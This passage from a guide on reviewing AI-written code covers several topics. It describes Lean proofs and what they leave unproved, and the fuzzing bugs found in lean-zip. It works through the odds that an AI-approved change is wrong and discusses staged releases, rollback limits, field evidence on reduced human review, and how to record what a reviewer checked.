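Property-based testing tries a rule on some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. Floyd and Hoare's methods produce such proofs, but a long proof by hand is as easy to get wrong as the program itself. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step. In Lean, a widely used one, a simplified transfer of money and a proof that it preserves the total look like this:

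```
def transfer (source target amount : Nat) : Nat × Nat :=
  (source - amount, target + amount)

theorem total_same (source target amount : Nat)
    (h : amount ≤ source) :
    (transfer source target amount).1 +
    (transfer source target amount).2 = source + target := by
  simp only [transfer]
  omega
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up, and `.1` and `.2` are the two new balances. The last two lines are the proof. The first line replaces `transfer` with its definition, and the second calls a procedure that solves this kind of arithmetic. The procedure builds a detailed proof, and a small core of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic.

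The condition `h` requires the source to have enough money. Without it, Lean would rightly reject the proof. `Nat` has no negative numbers, so 0 − 1 is 0, and sending a cent from an empty account would create a cent.

The reviewer can skip the proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it, but has to read the definition and the theorem and check that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and only gives a warning. The command `#print axioms total_same` lists everything the proof assumes, including any use of `sorry`.

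This division of labour suits AI because a wrong proof fails the check and the model can try again. In 2025, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* gave general-purpose models formal specifications and asked for both the code and the proof. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The AxDafny and VeruSAGE-Bench results mentioned earlier are over 90%, but they are for different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the models improved. Most of these tasks are much smaller than a payment service.

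### What a proof leaves unproved

As with contracts, the specification may be too weak. `total_same` would also be true of a `transfer` that moved no money.

The proof may describe a slightly different program from the one that runs. The Lean version takes two separate numbers, so it can't represent a merchant who refunds itself, where both balances are the same stored number. If the company runs a Python version of `transfer`, the theorem doesn't cover that code. Even a program written in Lean depends on Lean's compiler, its runtime (the supporting code that manages memory and files), and any unverified libraries it uses.

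For example, AI agents wrote most of lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, along with a proof that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original, up to a size limit. In 2026 the researcher Kiran Gopinathan had Claude run fuzzers on the library for more than 100 million runs and found two bugs.

One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, a part of the library that nobody had proved anything about. Each archive records the size of its contents, and the code reserved that much memory without comparing the figure with the actual size of the file. A tiny file with a huge false figure could crash the program.

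The other bug was in Lean's own runtime. The runtime adds a little space for bookkeeping to the size requested when it stores an array of bytes. If that size is close to the largest number the computer can represent, the sum wraps round to a small number. The runtime then reserves too little memory, and the program writes past the end of it. Every Lean program relies on this code, and proofs about lean-zip's own functions would not have covered it.

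The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code itself, so the theorem was still correct, but a user could have suffered a crash or worse.

An earlier study found the same pattern. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of servers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. A team with a verified program can therefore concentrate its fuzzing and reading on those three areas.

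## Deciding whether to accept the change

Suppose the refund change has passed its 300 tests, a reviewer has read the functions that handle money, and the extra checks have found no errors. The change may still contain one. To decide whether to accept it, the reviewer needs a rough idea of how likely an error is and how much harm it could do.

### How much an approval lowers the risk

Take 1,000 AI-written changes that have passed their tests, and suppose 167 of them are wrong, which is the 16.7% rate for Django patches. An AI reviewer now judges them all. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, in the experiment on Django patches described earlier, accepted 25 of 55 wrong patches (45%) and 33 of 35 correct ones (94%). At those rates:

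- It accepts about 76 of the 167 wrong changes.
- It accepts about 785 of the 833 correct ones.

That makes 861 accepted changes, of which 76, or 8.8%, are wrong. Shen and colleagues get the same result from their data.

The calculation is easier to reuse with odds. Before the review, the odds that a change is wrong are 1 to 5. A wrong change is about half as likely to be approved as a correct one (0.45 against 0.94), so an approval halves the odds, to about 1 to 10. The same halving applies to any starting odds, so if half of an agent's changes were wrong, about a third of the approved ones would still be wrong. A rejection is much stronger evidence than an approval. With starting odds of 1 to 5, about two-thirds of rejected changes are wrong.

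The 16.7% error rate is for patches that had already passed their tests, so a passing test run is no reason for the reviewer to lower it. It also comes from small patches to one project, so the starting figure for the refund change should probably be higher. But if only patches that break a clear requirement count as wrong, the starting figure is closer to 7%, and about 3% of the accepted changes are wrong.

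### Adding a second reviewer

When a second AI model also approves a change, its approval lowers the odds that the change is wrong by less than it would alone, because the two models miss many of the same errors. Of the 55 wrong patches, 21 got past both Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort, compared with about 13 if their misses had been independent.

| Approvals required | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
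|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 833 | 16.7% |
| Opus, medium effort | 79 | 785 | 9% |
| Opus and Haiku, with the misses they actually shared | 64 | About 700 | About 8% |
| Opus and Haiku, if their misses were independent | 40 | About 700 | About 5% |

The second approval takes the error rate from 9% to about 8%, and turns away somewhere between 50 and 95 more correct changes.

A person and a model seem to miss different bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source changes with known bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were found only later. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second in its top five comments. Of every 100 of these bugs, then, people caught 50 and the model caught another 32, for a total of 82.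 If the model had caught the bugs that people missed at its average rate of 71.9%, the total would have been 86, so the tendency to miss the same bugs lowers the total by only about four in 100.

A team shouldn't expect to catch 82% of its own bugs, because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody ever found and the models did considerably worse on one large company's private code. But the results suggest paying for a different kind of reviewer before paying for more reviews of the same kind. Yang and colleagues also found that pooling three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 2 to 5 percentage points more of the bugs, but cost more than three times as much. Pooling reviews from three different models did no better. Asking one model for a fuller list of findings caught 5 to 6 points more and cost slightly less than its normal review.

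### What would an error cost?

Suppose an error in the refund change affects one refund in 200 and loses $20 each time. At 10,000 refunds a day, the company loses $1,000 a day. The total loss is about $1,000 if somebody notices the next morning and about $90,000 if nobody notices for three months.

With an 8.8% chance that such an error exists, the expected loss is $88 in the first case and about $7,900 in the second. If another day of checking costs $800, it isn't worth it in the first case, but it is in the second if that day has more than about a one in ten chance of finding the error. A nightly comparison of the ledger with the bank's records might be a better use of the day, because it would expose many different errors sooner, including ones the reviewer never thought of.

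Expected loss is a poor guide when the company couldn't survive the worst case, or when other people would bear the loss, such as customers whose card numbers leak.

Few teams will put a dollar figure on every change, but they can ask the same questions without one. In *Vibe Coding Design Study*, ezyang argues that the question to ask is how high the stakes are, not whether to review the code. The stakes are higher if the code takes irreversible actions, has many users, handles money or private data, or runs automatically. They are lower if the code is for personal use, its output is easy to verify, and it stores no lasting data. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, also considers how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it. These questions cover some of the gradual loss of structure that a calculation of next month's losses would leave out.

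The stakes also vary within a change, so the checks can too. For the refund change and some related code, a company might decide:

| Part | Can an error be undone? | When would somebody notice? | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the refund email | A second email can correct it | The same day | Read one sample |
| Staff page with refund totals | Yes | Perhaps after weeks | Compare its totals with the ledger's |
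| Payment sent to the bank | Only if customers return the money | The next morning, with a nightly comparison | Read it along with everything it calls, test generated sequences of refunds, and limit the payout |
| Script that deletes old payment records | Only from a backup | Perhaps at the next audit | Run it on a copy first, and hide the records for a month before deleting them |

Developers can also lower the stakes of accepting a change. ezyang's example is tlparse, a program that turns logs into web pages. It has no side effects, so going back to an old version should be trivial, but new versions install automatically and most users don't know how to run an old one. ezyang suggests offering a stable version by default and a separate experimental one, and making it easy to keep several versions. A bad change would then do less harm, even without more careful review.

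### Releasing the change in stages

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of its users, watches what happens, and then increases the share. The refund service might start with 1% of merchants, chosen at random, who together make about 100 refunds a day.

If one refund in 200 goes wrong, a week at this stage has a 97% chance of including at least one failure. On average, 3.5 refunds will fail that week, compared with 350 under a full release. If one refund in 10,000 goes wrong, the chance of seeing a failure that week is about 7%. The arithmetic is the same as for random testing, but these are real requests, so there is no concern that the sample doesn't look like real use.

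Someone still has to notice the failures. Monitoring usually covers crashes, error messages and response times, none of which would reveal a refund of 96 that should have been 98. To catch that, the company needs a check that works on live refunds, such as the nightly comparison with the bank or a person who compares 20 refunds a day with the request. It also helps to decide beforehand what would stop the release, because otherwise people who want to finish it can explain away each odd result.

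A small stage is also a poor test of anything that depends on scale. With 1% of the traffic, a shared lock may never be busy. Even a full release can run for months before the conditions that trigger a fault occur, as Microsoft's July update did.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back means returning to the previous version of the code, or switching the new feature off. It stops the error from doing more harm, but it doesn't reverse what the faulty version has already done:

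- Money has left the account. The company can ask customers to return it, but can't make the bank undo the payments by reinstalling old code.
- Private data has reached people or places it shouldn't have. If a program wrote passwords to a log file, they are still there after the rollback.
- Wrong records remain in the database, and other programs may have used them. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that in some of Amazon's recent retail incidents, corrupted data took hours to unwind.

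Rollback sometimes fails. If the new version writes ledger entries that the old version can't read, rolling back could stop the whole service. A reviewer can test for this before the release by running the old version on a copy of data that the new one has written. Rollback also gets harder over time, because later changes may depend on the faulty one.

A team that plans to rely on rollback should first list anything the change can do that can't be undone. For refunds, that is mainly the request to the bank, so the function that sends it is worth reading closely even if the team only skims the rest.

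### Does somebody have to read every line?

Experienced programmers disagree about this. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026) that working with AI requires a better understanding of a system than working without it. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. But a reviewer can approve an AI-written change that already passes its tests while mistakenly believing they understand it.

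Reviewers are likely to overestimate how well they understand a code change. In one well-known study, people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and they did so more than they overestimated their knowledge of facts or procedures. AI-written code also tends to look right even when it is wrong, and automation bias can lead people to check it less.

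None of this evidence comes from code review, so we can only guess how large the effect is there. The hurdle he describes also isn't very reliable, since Naur's group B worked on a compiler it didn't understand. But a reviewer can easily set their own hurdle by writing down what the code should do with a new input and then running it. A wrong prediction reveals either a bug or a gap in the reviewer's understanding.

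Willison (2026) wrote in August that the key skill with coding agents is to instruct them confidently and then verify confidently that they made the right changes. Sometimes that means reading every line, but he says this has never been the most effective check. The experiments on human reviewers give his view considerable support. Most reviewers overlooked a missing range check that a single test with a negative number would have exposed.

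The two views conflict less than they seem to. Spinellis asks for understanding, which a person can lack even after reading every line. The verification Willison asks for also takes some understanding, because the reviewer has to choose what to verify. For example, a reviewer has to know that banks can reject refunds before writing a test for that case.

ezyang asks for different amounts of understanding depending on the stakes. For high-stakes code, the result should be indistinguishable from what the programmer would have written, and the easiest way to get there is to steer the model closely while it writes. For throwaway code, it can be fine not to look at the code at all, but someone still has to try the feature, and ezyang finds that this takes up most of the time on such projects.

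Some teams already accept changes without reading them. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub's AI can now approve changes as well as comment on them. Yang and colleagues think the evidence supports working without human reviewers only for narrow changes where an error would matter little.

Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, blames the outages of November 2026 on systems that people had designed, reviewed and tested in the old way. Woodruff worries that companies are now weakening a process that already wasn't good enough. The outages could also suggest that human review is overrated, so they don't settle how much to rely on it.

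### A company that doubled its output

The best field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which tracks 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. By the end of the study period, about 90% of changes carried the company's label for AI-written work.

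The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that were reverted, or undone after merging, fell slightly, whereas one might have expected it to rise if human reading had been preventing many serious errors. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, these developers were about five percentage points more likely than developers of other changes to open a bug fix in the same repository, but they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. Allowing for this, the remaining difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

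This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the changes were correct, because someone has to notice an error before reverting it. If fewer people read the code, fewer errors may come to light. People also often fix an error with a new edit instead of reverting the original change. The count of follow-up fixes covers only those by the same author, in the same repository, within two weeks, so it would miss a colleague's repair or a fault that is slow to appear, like Microsoft's July bug. Neither measure would detect duplication, such as a rule copied into five places.

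The number of bad changes can also grow while the share reverted stays steady. If a company keeps reverting 2% of its changes but doubles its output, it has twice as many bad changes to deal with. At this company, reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, all changes to 1.8 times, and bug fixes to 2.6 times. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones.

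The company also added AI review while it cut back on human review, so its record doesn't show what happens when changes get no review.

Other evidence points the other way. Osmani cites Faros AI figures covering 22,000 developers, in which incidents per change rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. As he points out, Faros sells products in this market, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways. Still, incidents are closer than reverts to what people care about, and both results could be true. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations said AI code had caused them an outage. That figure is less useful here because an organisation that merges thousands of changes a year needs only one bad change to be counted, and human-written code causes outages too.

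### Rules that require a senior engineer's approval

One response is to require an experienced person to approve AI-assisted changes. The best-known example is a reported Amazon policy that may not exist. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the Financial Times reported in March 2026, after a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site, that the company would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Fortune (2026) reported four severe incidents in one week, including six hours in which customers couldn't check out.

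Amazon says the report of new approval requirements is false. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon does seem to have tightened its rules for changes in general. NDTV, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained, describes a 90-day safety reset for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. An executive wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. According to Briefly, some of the failures happened because a rule requiring two people to authorise a change was missing or had been bypassed. The Stack reports that Amazon's cloud division separately introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an incident in December 2025.

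As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for any of these rules. A rule based on AI authorship may not work well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, it would have applied to nine changes in ten, too many to focus senior engineers' attention. The number of changes per reviewer there had already doubled, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. A rule based on stakes, like Amazon's list of critical systems, leaves senior engineers with fewer changes to approve and more time for each.

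### Writing down what was checked

An approval usually leaves a name and a date. Later readers can't tell from that whether the reviewer ran the code, read all of it or skimmed two functions, and they tend to assume the best. A few lines prevent this. For the refund change, they might be:

> I accepted the change for 1% of merchants for one week. All 300 tests pass, as do 12 more that a colleague wrote from the request without having seen the code. I read `refund` and everything it calls, looking for wrong units and for errors when two refunds happen at once. The total of all balances stayed the same in 10,000 generated refunds. I did not check the other 32 functions, refunds that the bank rejects, or speed under heavy use. I assumed that all payouts go through `send_to_bank` and that no other open change touches the card fee. Even if the change is wrong, no payment can be refunded for more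 than its amount. The nightly comparison should show errors by 8 a.m., and Priya can then switch refunds off, but we will not recover money already paid out.

Recording what the reviewer was looking for is more useful than recording which files they opened. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Statements by the change's author are also weak evidence that the code is correct. In one task from the same experiments, the description and a code comment both stated the intended behaviour, but the code didn't implement it, and every model approved the faulty condition. Anything the reviewer accepts on the agent's word belongs under "Assumed".

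The team can also use the "Not checked" line to plan the first week. They can send the bank a refund it will reject and run a load test before the other 99% of merchants get the new version.
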